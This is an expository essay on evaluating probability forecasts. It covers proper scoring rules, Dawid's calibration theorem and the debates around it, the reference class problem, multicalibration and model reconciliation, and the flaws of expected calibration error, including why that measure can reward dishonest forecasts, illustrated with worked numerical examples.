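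For the Brier score, w(t) is always 2, so all values of t count equally. For the log score, it is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 when t is 0.5 and about 101 when t is 0.01 or 0.99. These different weights explain the disagreement in the table. A firm that relies on the 75% forecast makes the wrong choice when t is between 0.75 and 0.90, and a firm that relies on the 99% forecast does so when t is between 0.90 and 0.99. The first range is wider, but the log score gives much more weight to the second.

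The log score suits uses where the difference between 1% and 10% matters a lot, such as screening for rare disasters. The Brier score suits uses where the threshold for a decision could be any probability. The log score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens. That may be appropriate for a claim of certainty, but it lets one answer determine the result of a thousand-question test.

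Philosophical arguments about accuracy only partly narrow the choice of scoring rule. Joyce considers requiring that random changes to a credence not improve its score on average. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 that a ball drawn from an urn will be black, and it is black. A pill will move the credence up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. Taking it makes the average penalty slightly worse under the Brier and log scores, but slightly better under the spherical score, which is also proper. The requirement would therefore exclude the spherical score, but it wouldn't settle the choice between the other two, and Joyce treats it as optional.

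The usual averages count every claim equally, even though a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than a wrong answer about a football score. Joyce describes the dispute over whether claims should count equally without settling it. Defenders of equal treatment say that the stakes affect how important it is to be accurate, not how accurate a belief is. That seems right as an account of accuracy, but someone deciding whether to use an AI system will often care about the stakes as well.

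### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Scoring rules are defined without reference to frequencies, but coherence still commits a forecaster to a belief about them. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid proves that a coherent forecaster who learns the outcome of each event before forecasting the next must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. The proof extends an unpublished 1962 result by the statistician John Pratt.

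Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day. An evaluator picks some of the days to check, using any rule that relies only on what the forecaster knew when making each forecast, such as picking days with forecasts near 30% or days that follow a rainy day. If the evaluator never stops picking days, the forecaster must assign probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days, among the days picked, shrinking to zero.

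In the proof, each day's forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, given everything that has happened so far. The forecaster therefore expects the difference between outcome and forecast to be zero on average, whatever the earlier differences were. Each difference has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average difference over n days has a variance of at most 1/(4n). After 10,000 days, the forecaster expects the average difference to be typically no more than half a percentage point. Dawid then uses a theorem about sequences of this kind to show that the average difference goes to zero.

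The theorem requires feedback. Suppose a hundred claims are either all true or all false, and a forecaster gives each of them 50% without learning any outcomes. The forecaster is coherent but knows in advance that the share that are true will be 0% or 100%. With feedback, the first outcome would reveal all the others. A language model that answers a thousand exam questions without learning which answers were right also gets no feedback, so the theorem gives it no reason to expect good calibration.

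The theorem has the awkward consequence that a coherent forecaster must attribute its own miscalibration to luck. Suppose a forecaster announces its median estimate of each day's maximum temperature, and 80% of the maximums turn out higher. A coherent forecaster has already taken the whole record into account in each forecast, so it can't correct for the pattern by announcing higher temperatures, even though that seems sensible. Dawid concludes that someone who recalibrates forecasts of this kind is incoherent.

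### Is long-run calibration idle?

Seidenfeld concluded in 1985 that long-run calibration is useless as a standard. Every coherent forecaster who gets feedback assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, whatever they believe, so expecting to be calibrated gives no one a reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. For example, Kadane's imagined forecaster, who is sure that it will rain on odd days and no others, is as confident of being calibrated as the best meteorologist.

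Dawid drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and sensible ones know that they might be. A theory that makes them give this possibility zero probability conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that nobody should give zero probability to something that could happen. Dawid wrote that this shook his confidence that coherence applies universally. He thought that bad calibration discredits the model behind the forecasts, and that the forecaster should change or replace it even though doing so is incoherent. He admitted that the replacement might not do better.

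In his comment, Kadane defends coherence. He argues that to have the probabilities the theorem requires, a forecaster would have to anticipate every possible discovery and decide in advance how to respond to it, which no human can do. Someone who had done this would have no obvious reason to change their mind later. *The calibration question* takes a middle position, in which a subjectivist may attribute a bad record to luck but has to weigh that against the possibility that their knowledge was inadequate.

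Seidenfeld and Dawid address different questions. Seidenfeld considers what forecasters can learn from their own expectations before the outcomes arrive, and he seems to be right about that. Dawid considers what to make of the record afterwards. Suppose a system forecasts 1,000 events one at a time with feedback, gives each of them 90%, and 800 happen. By the system's own probabilities, the chance of a result that low is less than one in a billion billion, so an evaluator can conclude from this finite record that the system's model is wrong.

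The dilemma is also much less serious for AI systems than for people. Dawid says it would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users treat it as provisional and change it when its predictions conflict with reality. Likewise, an evaluator is outside the AI system and need not share its certainty about its own calibration.

Dawid also shows that an ordinary calibration check can miss a bad model. Suppose a forecaster assumes that rain on one day is unrelated to rain on the next, and bases each forecast on the share of rainy days so far. In fact it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days after rain and 20% of days after a dry day. The forecasts settle at 50%, so the forecaster appears well calibrated. An evaluator who checks only the days after rain will find that the forecasts were 50% but it rained on 80% of those days.

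### Does checking calibration make someone a frequentist?

The election forecaster Nate Silver favours Bayesian methods, but he wrote that calibration may be the most important test of a forecast. The statistician Larry Wasserman concluded from this in a blog post that Silver is a frequentist.

Andrew Gelman disagreed in *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics*. He noted that the first chapter of *Bayesian Data Analysis*, a textbook he co-wrote, checks forecasts against frequencies. In his account, a Bayesian checks how often the event happened among cases that received a given forecast, while a frequentist wants a method whose error rate holds for every possible value of the model's unknown quantities.

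For example, if half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 50% of the time, someone who draws a coin at random and can't tell its type should give heads a probability of 70%. Over many draws, about 70% of the tosses will be heads, so these forecasts pass Gelman's Bayesian check. But 70% is wrong for each type of coin, so the forecasts have no guarantee that holds for both types.

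Wasserman replied in the comments that Silver's test involves no unknown quantities of this sort. Each day the forecaster gives a number, it rains or it doesn't, and we compare the numbers with the frequencies. He agreed that both Bayesians and frequentists should care about calibration. Gelman accepted that calibration is a frequentist concept, but added that it is important to Bayesians too and that the two labels don't exclude each other. The philosopher Deborah Mayo objected that it is confusing to say a method has Bayesian foundations if frequencies justify it.

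Wasserman seems to be right that the check uses the same arithmetic whoever does it, so using it can't show whether someone is a frequentist or a Bayesian. Mayo's objection applies only to someone who thinks that good frequencies are what justify a credence. A Bayesian can instead treat them as evidence about whether the model behind the credence is sound, as Dawid does. Gelman also expected Silver to accept checks on smaller groups of forecasts, such as those for southern states or for states that Obama won in 2008, as long as nobody chose the groups by looking at the new results. Dawid's theorem puts the same condition on the days an evaluator may pick.

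## A third standard: matching frequencies in many classes at once

Once evaluators start checking forecasts on smaller groups, such as southern states or days after rain, they have no obvious place to stop. Multicalibration still tests forecasts against frequencies, but it requires a match in every class on a long list, so evaluators don't have to find the one right class.

### From groups to individuals and back

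In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid explains why someone might give up that search. In 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid thinks the figure came from the website of a genetics company, which gave "up to 87%" as the risk by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie had such a mutation, but she also belonged to many other groups, whose rates may have been different.

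Dawid calls this kind of reasoning "group to individual" because it applies a frequency in a group to one member. He shows how it can go wrong using the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. If Karl fails 10% of his exams and 40% of students fail statistics, both figures are sensible estimates of his risk, but each leaves out information that the other includes. There is a method for combining them, but Dawid calls it highly non-trivial to use.

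Bayesians can justify using a group frequency if they regard the cases as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect the probability they assign to them. De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series this way must believe that it has a long-run frequency, and would use that frequency as the probability for each case if they learned it. The students don't have to be alike, as long as the forecaster can't tell the strong ones from the weak ones. But a forecaster who learns that Karl is unusually bright can no longer use the general failure rate for him.

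Matching people more closely doesn't solve the problem. An insurer estimating the risk that Sam will die within a year could compare him with people of the same age, then with people of the same age and smoking habits, and so on. Each added detail shrinks the group until only Sam is left, and the frequency of death in a group of one is either 0 or 1.

Dawid therefore tries the opposite direction, "individual to group". He takes the forecasts for individuals as given, wherever they come from, and tests them against frequencies in groups. He describes four tests, each stricter than the last.

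| Test | Where the average forecast must match the frequency |
|---|---|
| Overall calibration | Over all days together |
| Probability calibration (the ordinary kind) | Among days with the same forecast |
| Subset calibration | On any days picked without using the weather or the forecaster's information, such as every second day |
| Information-based calibration | On any days picked using only what the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays after two wet days |

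In a place where wet and dry days alternate, someone who always says 50% has perfect overall calibration and perfect probability calibration. They fail the subset test, because the subset made up of every second day is either all wet or all dry. The forecaster in the previous section who overlooked that rain tends to follow rain passes all three of these tests and fails only the information-based one.

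Passing the strictest test almost determines what the forecasts must be. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and both pass, the difference between their forecasts must shrink to zero as the series goes on. For example, if they know only which of nine risk categories each offender belongs to, their forecasts for each offender must approach the reoffending rate of that offender's category.

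However, this result is about an infinite series, so a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass. No forecasting method can guarantee a pass for every possible sequence of outcomes. The probabilities also depend on the forecaster's information. A better-informed forecaster may pass with quite different numbers, although these will average 40% over the cases that the less informed forecaster puts at 40%. Dawid doesn't think either forecaster is estimating an objective individual risk, because in his view "there are no such things".

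### Multicalibration

Multicalibration is a version of Dawid's strictest test for finite data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* notes that Dawid had anticipated something like it in the 1980s. An evaluator draws up a list of classes and sets a tolerance ε, such as 0.05. The forecasts are multicalibrated on that list if, for every class S and every forecast level v,

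|average outcome − average forecast| ≤ ε, among members of S with forecasts close to v

An outcome counts as 1 or 0, so the average outcome is the frequency. The evaluator has to check each forecast level separately because errors can cancel out. If a model forecasts 90% for half of a class and 10% for the other half, its average forecast is 50%. That average would match the overall frequency even if the event happened to 50% of the people in each half.

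Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a method for turning any model into a multicalibrated one. It searches for a class, or a forecast level within a class, where the forecasts and the frequency differ by more than ε. It shifts all the forecasts there by the size of the gap, and repeats the process until no gap is larger than ε.

For example, a lender's model might assign each of 200 applicants a 40% risk of default. The evaluator's list has four classes: young, older, urban and rural.

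| Applicants | Defaults | Forecast at first | After the shifts by age | After the shifts by location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, urban | 30 of 50 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Young, rural | 20 of 50 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Older, urban | 20 of 50 | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Older, rural | 10 of 50 | 40% | 30% | 20% |

Of the 200 applicants, 80 default, so the model starts out calibrated. But 50% of the young applicants default and only 30% of the older ones, so the method raises the forecasts for the young by ten points and lowers those for the older applicants by ten. Urban applicants now have an average forecast of 40% but a default rate of 50%, so the method raises their forecasts by ten points. This pushes the average forecast for young applicants up to 55%, which is too high, and lowering the rural forecasts by ten points brings it back to 50%. Correcting the forecasts for one class can make them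 wrong for an overlapping class, so the method has to keep checking.

It can't go on forever, because each shift improves the Brier score and the Brier score can't fall below zero. If the gap is d, shifting a forecast f for someone with outcome y reduces the squared error by

(f − y)² − (f + d − y)² = 2d(y − f) − d²

The average of y − f over the class is d, so the average reduction is 2d² − d² = d². If the class makes up a share s of the population, the overall Brier score falls by s × d². Each shift in the lender's example affects half of the applicants and closes a gap of 0.1, so it lowers the score by 0.005. The four shifts together lower it from 0.24 to 0.22.

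If the method corrects only groups that contain at least 10% of the population and have gaps of at least five percentage points, each shift lowers the Brier score by at least 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.00025. A model that starts with a score of 0.2 therefore needs at most 800 shifts.

Multicalibration still doesn't determine what each person's probability should be. Two models can both be multicalibrated on the same list of classes and give the same people very different probabilities, because the list may leave out the classes that would show which model is wrong.

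### How two models can correct each other

When two models disagree about many people, those people form a class that an evaluator can check. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth and the philosophers Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein build a procedure on this idea.

Suppose Model L gives a probability of 0.3 to each of 200 people, Model H gives the same people 0.6, and 100 of them have the outcome. The frequency is 0.5, so L is off by 0.2 and H by 0.1. If the outcomes are independent, the observed outcomes are about 630,000 times as probable under H's forecasts as under L's. The procedure therefore shifts L's forecasts to 0.5, which lowers its mean squared error on these people from 0.29 to 0.25. The models now differ by 0.1. If that still counts as a disagreement, the procedure shifts H's forecasts to 0.5 as well, which lowers its error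 from 0.26 to 0.25.

Usually, each model's forecast is higher than the other's for some people and lower for others. If the procedure put all these people into one class, the differences could cancel out, so it puts the people for whom L gives the higher forecast in one class and those for whom H does in another. Within each class, the models' average forecasts differ, so they can't both match the frequency.

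Comparing two models avoids a weakness of testing one model alone. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that if someone who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass a test, then a forecaster without that knowledge can also pass it. But when two forecasters often disagree, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong.

Before starting, the users choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement (ε) and what share of people may be left with one (α). When the procedure ends, the models are guaranteed to differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people, and neither model has a worse Brier score than it started with. In each round, one of the two classes must contain at least α/2 of the population, and one model must be off by at least ε/2 there. Correcting that model lowers its Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8, or at least half that after the procedure rounds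 the correction. If α and ε are both 0.05 and both models start with a Brier score of 0.1, the procedure needs at most 25,600 rounds, which a computer can easily run.

These calculations treat the frequencies as exactly known. In practice, the users have to estimate them from a random sample of the population, and they can't reuse the data that trained either model. The required sample size grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²). It doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how much data is recorded about each person.

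*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* seems optimistic in calling this a remarkably small amount of data. With α and ε at 0.05, the full formula shows that about 900 million cases are enough to be 95% sure that disagreements of more than five points affect fewer than 10% of people. That is a worst-case figure, and real models may need far fewer cases. Two of the procedure's three inventors have since suggested that about 34,000 cases could be enough for a similar goal, but that figure leaves out the formula's constant factors, so it is not a guarantee.

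### The reference class problem for one person and at scale

The same two inventors distinguish two versions of the reference class problem. The individual version concerns a single case, such as Karl, who belongs to classes with conflicting frequencies. The version "at scale" arises when two models match the frequencies in every class that anyone has checked, yet give substantially different probabilities to many people. For example, a hospital that sent nurses to the patients with the highest predicted risk of returning would face this problem if two equally accurate models picked different patients.

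Roth and his co-author argue that the problem gets easier with scale, even though a model that makes thousands of predictions may seem to repeat the arbitrary choice of class thousands of times. If two models disagree about thousands of patients, the hospital can check how many of those patients returned and correct the models before it relies on either one. If the models disagree only about Karl, the hospital will have one outcome and no useful frequency. They therefore claim to have resolved the problem at scale, to within whatever tolerance the data allow, but not for a single individual.

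This argument seems sound for populations that resemble the sample. It is consistent with the many cases in which researchers have found equally accurate models that disagree, because those researchers were choosing among models of a fixed kind, such as decision trees of limited depth. A corrected model can be of a different kind. It may include an extra instruction such as "add 0.2 for anyone about whom these two models disagreed". A bank that has to use a simple scoring formula might not be able to add such instructions, and might then be left with conflicting models.

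### Höltgen's account of what probabilities are for

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. On this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method. The method first abstracts, selecting some information about the case and ignoring the rest, and then turns that information into a number. Jolie's doctors, for example, presumably treated her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a rate.

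Höltgen thinks even the odds in a casino depend on such choices. Most people assume a roulette wheel is fair and ignore everything else about it. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used more information and predicted the results better. So there is no single right probability, and the question is which method is useful.

Höltgen answers that a method is useful if it is calibrated on the right sets of events. Calibration is broader here than usual, because the forecasts for a set can differ from each other as long as they add up to the number of events in it that happen. The right sets are those with equal utility, where utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome.

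Let uᵢ(1) be the utility a person gets if event i happens and uᵢ(0) the utility if it doesn't. Suppose the forecasts pᵢ are calibrated on every set of events with the same uᵢ(1), and on every set with the same uᵢ(0). Then

Σ [yᵢ uᵢ(1) + (1 − yᵢ) uᵢ(0)] = Σ [pᵢ uᵢ(1) + (1 − pᵢ) uᵢ(0)]

The left side is the cumulative utility the person actually receives, and the right side is the total the forecasts lead them to expect. Grouping the terms by utility shows why the two are equal. If ten events would each bring a utility of −3, the total from them depends only on how many happen, and that number equals the sum of their forecasts.

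Höltgen illustrates this with umbrellas. Carrying one on a dry day has a utility of −1, getting caught in the rain without one has a utility of −3, and the other two outcomes count as 0. Carrying an umbrella has the higher expected utility when the chance of rain is above 25%. Suppose the forecast is 10% on 60 days, of which 6 are wet, and 50% on 40 days, of which 20 are wet. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the days with a 50% forecast expects a total utility of 60 × (−0.3) + 40 × (−0.5) = −38. They get wet 6 times and carry the umbrella needlessly 20 times, which also comes to −38. Always carrying it would have given a total utility of −74, and never carrying it −78.

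This person needs the forecasts to match the overall frequency of rain on the days with an umbrella and on the days without one. Someone who minds rain less will take an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is higher. Forecasts that are calibrated at each level work for both people, and Höltgen gives this as the reason people expect ordinary calibration from weather forecasters.

The result also supports maximizing expected utility, because if the calibration condition holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total will also have the higher actual total. But the condition can be very demanding. If the value of an umbrella also depends on the wind, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on windy and calm days. Comparing every possible sequence of decisions this way would require perfect forecasts of 0 or 1.

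The theorem describes what follows from calibration but can't show that future forecasts will be calibrated. Höltgen relies on past performance for that. If a method's forecasts are 20 points too high on average across a population, then at most 0.4% of all possible samples of 500 cases would show an average excess below five points. A good record is therefore strong evidence about a population, as long as the sample is unbiased and future cases come from the same population.

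### Who picks the classes

In Höltgen's account, the choice of classes depends on the goals of whoever uses the forecasts, so a doctor and an insurer may reasonably want different sets. In multicalibration, whoever draws up the list of classes makes the choice, and calibration isn't guaranteed for a group they leave out.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* proposes that the owner of a model attach a fixed set of data to it and let anyone name a class for which they think the forecasts are wrong. If the class is large enough and the forecasts for it are substantially off, the owner must correct the model. The procedure adds random noise to its calculations to keep critics from exploiting chance patterns in the data. The owner can therefore use the same data to check a number of challenges that grows exponentially with the number of cases.

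This makes the choice much less arbitrary, but critics can define classes only by information that someone has recorded. Reconciliation also requires models that disagree. Two language models trained on mostly the same text could make the same mistake about the same people, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Höltgen has a different doubt about methods that adjust forecasts to past frequencies. He thinks applying them to many small groups is not much better than giving everyone their group's average. That seems too harsh for the shifts described above, which add the same amount to each forecast in a class. If a model gives two applicants in the same class 30% and 50%, their forecasts will still be 20 points apart after the shift.

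### How data run out

The number of cases an evaluator needs grows slowly as classes are added to the list, but quickly as the classes get narrower. By a standard bound, about 740 members are enough to estimate the frequency in one class to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Doing this for 1,000 classes at once takes about 2,100 members in each, and for a million classes about 3,500. If a class makes up only 1% of the population, finding 2,100 members takes about 210,000 cases. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person divide a population into more than a million groups, so even a million cases would average only about one per group.

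According to Dawid, a forecaster who uses everything known about a prisoner might make sharper forecasts, but they would be hard to check. He thinks it may be worthwhile in court to give up that possible sharpness and use only a few simple characteristics, so that others can test the forecasts. He also thinks the law could specify which characteristics count.

Reconciliation has the same weakness with small groups. For a class with share s of the population, the average forecasts of two reconciled models can differ by up to α/s + ε. With α and ε at 0.05, that is 15 percentage points for half of the population. For a minority of 5%, it is more than 100 points, which is no limit, because all the remaining disagreements could be about members of that minority. This is a serious gap in a method that grew out of concerns about fairness, although an evaluator could reduce it by checking the minority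 as a separate class.

### What remains uncertain about individuals

Even complete agreement between models wouldn't show that they are right about anyone. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* compares two imaginary worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose a random half of all days before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and no others. Nobody could use a record of the weather to tell these worlds apart. Two forecasters who both say 50% may agree forever, and the procedure will give them no reason to change. If a third forecaster did better on new days, the first two would have to admit that their model was wrong.

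The procedure may also leave some disagreements unresolved. If two models agree to within one point on 99% of people, a person named Kasey may be in the other 1%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* concedes that it can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. It suggests that, because such cases are rare, an institution could refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is better for the person. Using the more favorable forecast seems reasonable for a loan, where the lender can absorb a few extra losses, but it is harder to defend for parole, where it could put other people at risk.

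## Whether calibration error should count as a score

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the standard measure of calibration in machine learning is a single number, expected calibration error. Evaluators could rank AI systems by this number if a lower value meant a better forecaster.

Expected calibration error summarizes a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency (vertical) against stated probability (horizontal). Each point represents a bin of forecasts, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points all lie on the diagonal. System A, which gave 50% to every question, has one point, on the diagonal. System B has one point at 90% stated and 80% observed, and another at 10% stated and 20% observed. Expected calibration error is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of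 forecasts in each bin. The diagram also shows the direction of the error, which the average does not. B's upper point is below the diagonal because B is overconfident, while the underconfident System C has its upper point above it.

### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score has three parts. If the forecasts are grouped by stated probability, with n_k forecasts of p_k in group k, then

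Brier score = Σ (n_k / N) (p_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k / N) (f_k − f)² + f (1 − f)

Here f_k is the share of events in group k that came true, and f, the base rate, is the share of all N events that did. The first part is calibration error with the gaps squared. The second is discrimination, which measures how far the groups' frequencies spread around the base rate. It has a minus sign because more spread means a better score. The third is the uncertainty in the base rate, which depends only on the questions.

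| System | Expected calibration error | Squared calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, corrected to 80% and 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A beats B on calibration error but loses on the Brier score, because calibration error leaves out discrimination. Miscalibration worsens B's Brier score by 0.01, but separating likely events from unlikely ones improves it by 0.09. If B had said 100% and 0% instead of 90% and 10%, its calibration error would have doubled to 0.20. Its Brier score would have been 0.20, still better than A's, though its log score would have been infinite. C is a starker example, with the same calibration error as B but a Brier score of only 0.01.

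*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) surveys ways to measure calibration. It concludes that calibration alone can't show that a predictor is good, since a predictor that always states the base rate is calibrated.

But they also point out a weakness of squared error. A high Brier score may mean either that the events were hard to predict or that the forecaster was poor, whereas a calibration error near zero means much the same thing on any set of questions. Knowing how much of a bad score comes from miscalibration is also useful, because a developer can often reduce that part using past results. Correcting B's numbers would lower its score from 0.17 to 0.16, but any further improvement would require better information about the events. These are good reasons to report calibration error alongside a proper score, but not to rank systems by it.

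### How dishonest forecasts can win

Ranking by calibration error also gives forecasters a reason to misreport what they believe. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, made this case with a forecaster in Chicago who says every day that the chance of rain is 20%. It rains there on about one day in five, so this forecaster is almost perfectly calibrated without using any information about the day's weather. The forecaster's Brier score is about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, worse than the roughly 0.13 of working forecasters. But working forecasters have some calibration error, so they could rank higher by reporting the base rate every day instead of what they believe.

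An example with two independent events shows why calibration error is improper. Suppose a forecaster believes that one event has a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance.

| Report | Expected calibration error, on average | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (honest) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Each honest forecast is alone in its bin, so its gap is 0.1 if the likelier result occurs and 0.9 if it doesn't, which gives an expected gap of 0.18. If the forecaster says 50% twice, the error is zero when exactly one of the events happens, which the forecaster thinks is 82% likely, and 0.5 otherwise. Lying therefore halves the expected calibration error, from 0.18 to 0.09. If the gaps are squared, lying still halves the expected error, from 0.09 to 0.045.

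In Seidenfeld's other example, a forecaster misreports a probability to improve their calibration record. Suppose they have said 50% on 19 days and it rained on 9 of them. Today rain is certain. If they say 100%, the old forecasts remain slightly off and the calibration error over the 20 days is 0.025. If they say 50%, it will have rained on 10 of the 20 days given that forecast, and the error will be zero. The Brier score penalizes the false report by adding 0.25 for that day, whereas the honest forecast of 100% would add nothing.

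*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that under every calibration measure known before it, replacing each forecast with the average of all the forecasts never increases a forecaster's error, whatever the outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. With 1,000 such events, always saying 50% gives an expected calibration error of about 0.013. Reporting the true probabilities gives about 0.48, because no two forecasts are the same and each is compared with a single outcome. Sorting these honest forecasts into ten bins lowers their expected error to about 0.025, still nearly twice the error from always saying 50%.

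Even if an AI system intends no deception, a developer who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest calibration error will tend to pick one whose forecasts stay close to the base rate.

### Bins

Another problem with calibration error is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly, even when every forecast is honest. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two cases, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. A forecaster who says 50% for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% for the event that happens and 49.9% for the other, the calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, even though the forecasts have become slightly more accurate.

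Grouping the forecasts into wider bins doesn't solve the problem, because the error then depends on the number of bins. With an odd number of equal bins, both forecasts fall in the middle bin and the error is zero, but with an even number, a boundary at 50% separates them and the error is about one half. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

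Wide bins can also hide errors. If claims given 81% come true 89% of the time, and an equal number given 89% come true 81% of the time, a bin from 80% to 90% shows no error. Narrow bins would reveal both gaps, but they contain fewer forecasts, so luck affects each frequency more.

### Luck

Luck raises calibration error on average, because a gap in either direction counts as an error. If 90% and 10% had been exactly the right probabilities for B's questions, and the events were independent, B's calibration error would still have averaged about 0.033. So even a perfect forecaster should expect an error about a third as large as B's 0.10.

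A perfectly calibrated system would do as badly as B did in its upper group about one time in forty, so an evaluator who tested forty such systems on 50 questions each should expect about one result that bad. For both groups together, a calibrated system would make 20 or more errors in 100 answers at 90% confidence only about 0.2% of the time, so B is very probably overconfident.

### Dependence

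These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and a forecaster who doesn't know which has to forecast 100 tosses before the first one. A 50% chance of heads is a sensible forecast for each toss, but the calibration error is certain to be 0.50. An evaluator who assumed independence would conclude that the forecaster was very badly calibrated, since 100 tosses of a fair coin would almost never all land the same way. The Brier score is 0.25, which is what the forecaster expected.

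Much weaker dependence also matters. If each pair of outcomes in B's upper group had a correlation of just 0.1, the 50 questions would provide about as much information about the true frequency as eight or nine independent ones. The observed share would then typically differ from 90% by about ten percentage points through luck alone, so a share of 80% would be unremarkable. Many questions put to forecasting systems are related, such as those about several countries' inflation in the same year. Dependence also makes an average Brier score a less reliable guide to future performance, but it doesn't make honest forecasts a bad strategy.

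### Recalibration and coherence

Correcting a system's stated probabilities to account for a bad calibration record can make them incoherent if each forecast is corrected separately. Suppose a system gives three candidates chances of 60%, 30% and 10% of winning an election. In its record, which consists mostly of unrelated yes-or-no questions, claims at 60% came true only half the time, while claims at 30% and 10% came true as often as stated. The corrected chances are 50%, 30% and 10%, which add up to 90% even though one of the three must win.

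Adding three and a third points to each candidate's probability would restore coherence and lower the total squared error whoever won, but none of the probabilities would then match the record. An evaluator can avoid this conflict by recalibrating whole sets of probabilities together, although this requires a record of similar three-way races, and there may be few of them.

### Repaired measures

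Gopalan and Hu list four properties that people want in a measure of calibration error. It should remain useful for making decisions, be possible to estimate efficiently from a sample, change little when the forecasts change slightly, and extend to questions with more than two possible answers. They find that expected calibration error has only the first property and that no known measure has all four.

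**Distance from calibration**, which Błasiok and colleagues propose as the ideal, is the smallest average change that would make a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated. For the forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%, it is at most 0.001, because moving both to 50% would calibrate them. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proves that this distance is never larger than expected calibration error. It can be smaller, as it is for B's forecasts. Correcting all of them to 80% or 20% changes them by 0.10 on average. An evaluator who knows the outcomes could instead change five forecasts from 90% to 10% for events that did not happen, and five from 10% to 90% for events that did. Both groups would then be perfectly calibrated, with an average change of only 10 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.08.

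The definition is intuitive but hard to apply, because the nearest calibrated forecasts may depend on details of the individual cases. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a measure based only on forecasts and outcomes can't estimate the distance closely. Ignoring constant factors, if one of the best such measures gives 0.01, the distance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10.

**Smooth calibration error** is one of those measures. The evaluator gives each forecast level a weight between −1 and 1, multiplies each forecast's gap (outcome minus stated probability) by its weight, and takes the average. The error is the largest average any choice of weights can produce. Gopalan and Hu show that with no other restriction on the weights, this would be expected calibration error. The smooth version also requires that two weights differ by no more than their forecasts do. The weights for 49.9% and 50.1%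 must therefore be almost equal, so their gaps nearly cancel and the error is about 0.0005. For B, the most effective weights are −0.4 at 90% and 0.4 at 10%, which give an error of 0.04.

This measure doesn't require bins, but it is harder to explain to a user than an average gap of ten points. Gopalan and Hu add that it doesn't extend well to questions with many possible answers. For evaluators who want to keep their bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the boundaries by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting error. The total is an upper bound on the distance from calibration, but with ten bins this method adds 0.10 to every system's error, as much as B's entire original error.

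### Truthful measures

None of these repairs removes the incentive to misreport. System C could still cut its smooth calibration error from 0.04 to zero by always stating 50%. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that is truthful (honest forecasts have the lowest expected error), complete (a calibrated forecaster's error shrinks to zero as the test gets longer) and sound (a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not). The Brier score is truthful but not complete, because an honest forecaster of coin tosses scores 0.25 however long the test is.

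Hartline and colleagues found a measure with all three properties for tests in which the system gives all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. To calculate this measure, the averaged two-bin error, the evaluator divides the scale from 0 to 1 into two bins, adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each bin, and squares each total. The evaluator then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all possible dividing points. For B, any point between 10% and 90% separates its two groups, whose totals are −5 and 5, so the error is (25 + 25) / 100² = 0.005. Any other point puts all the forecasts in one bin, where the totals cancel and the error is 0. The average is therefore 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004.

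The measure is truthful because it doesn't divide each bin's total by the size of the bin. Luck then adds the same expected amount to the error whatever the forecaster says, so the forecaster gains nothing by merging forecasts into one large group.

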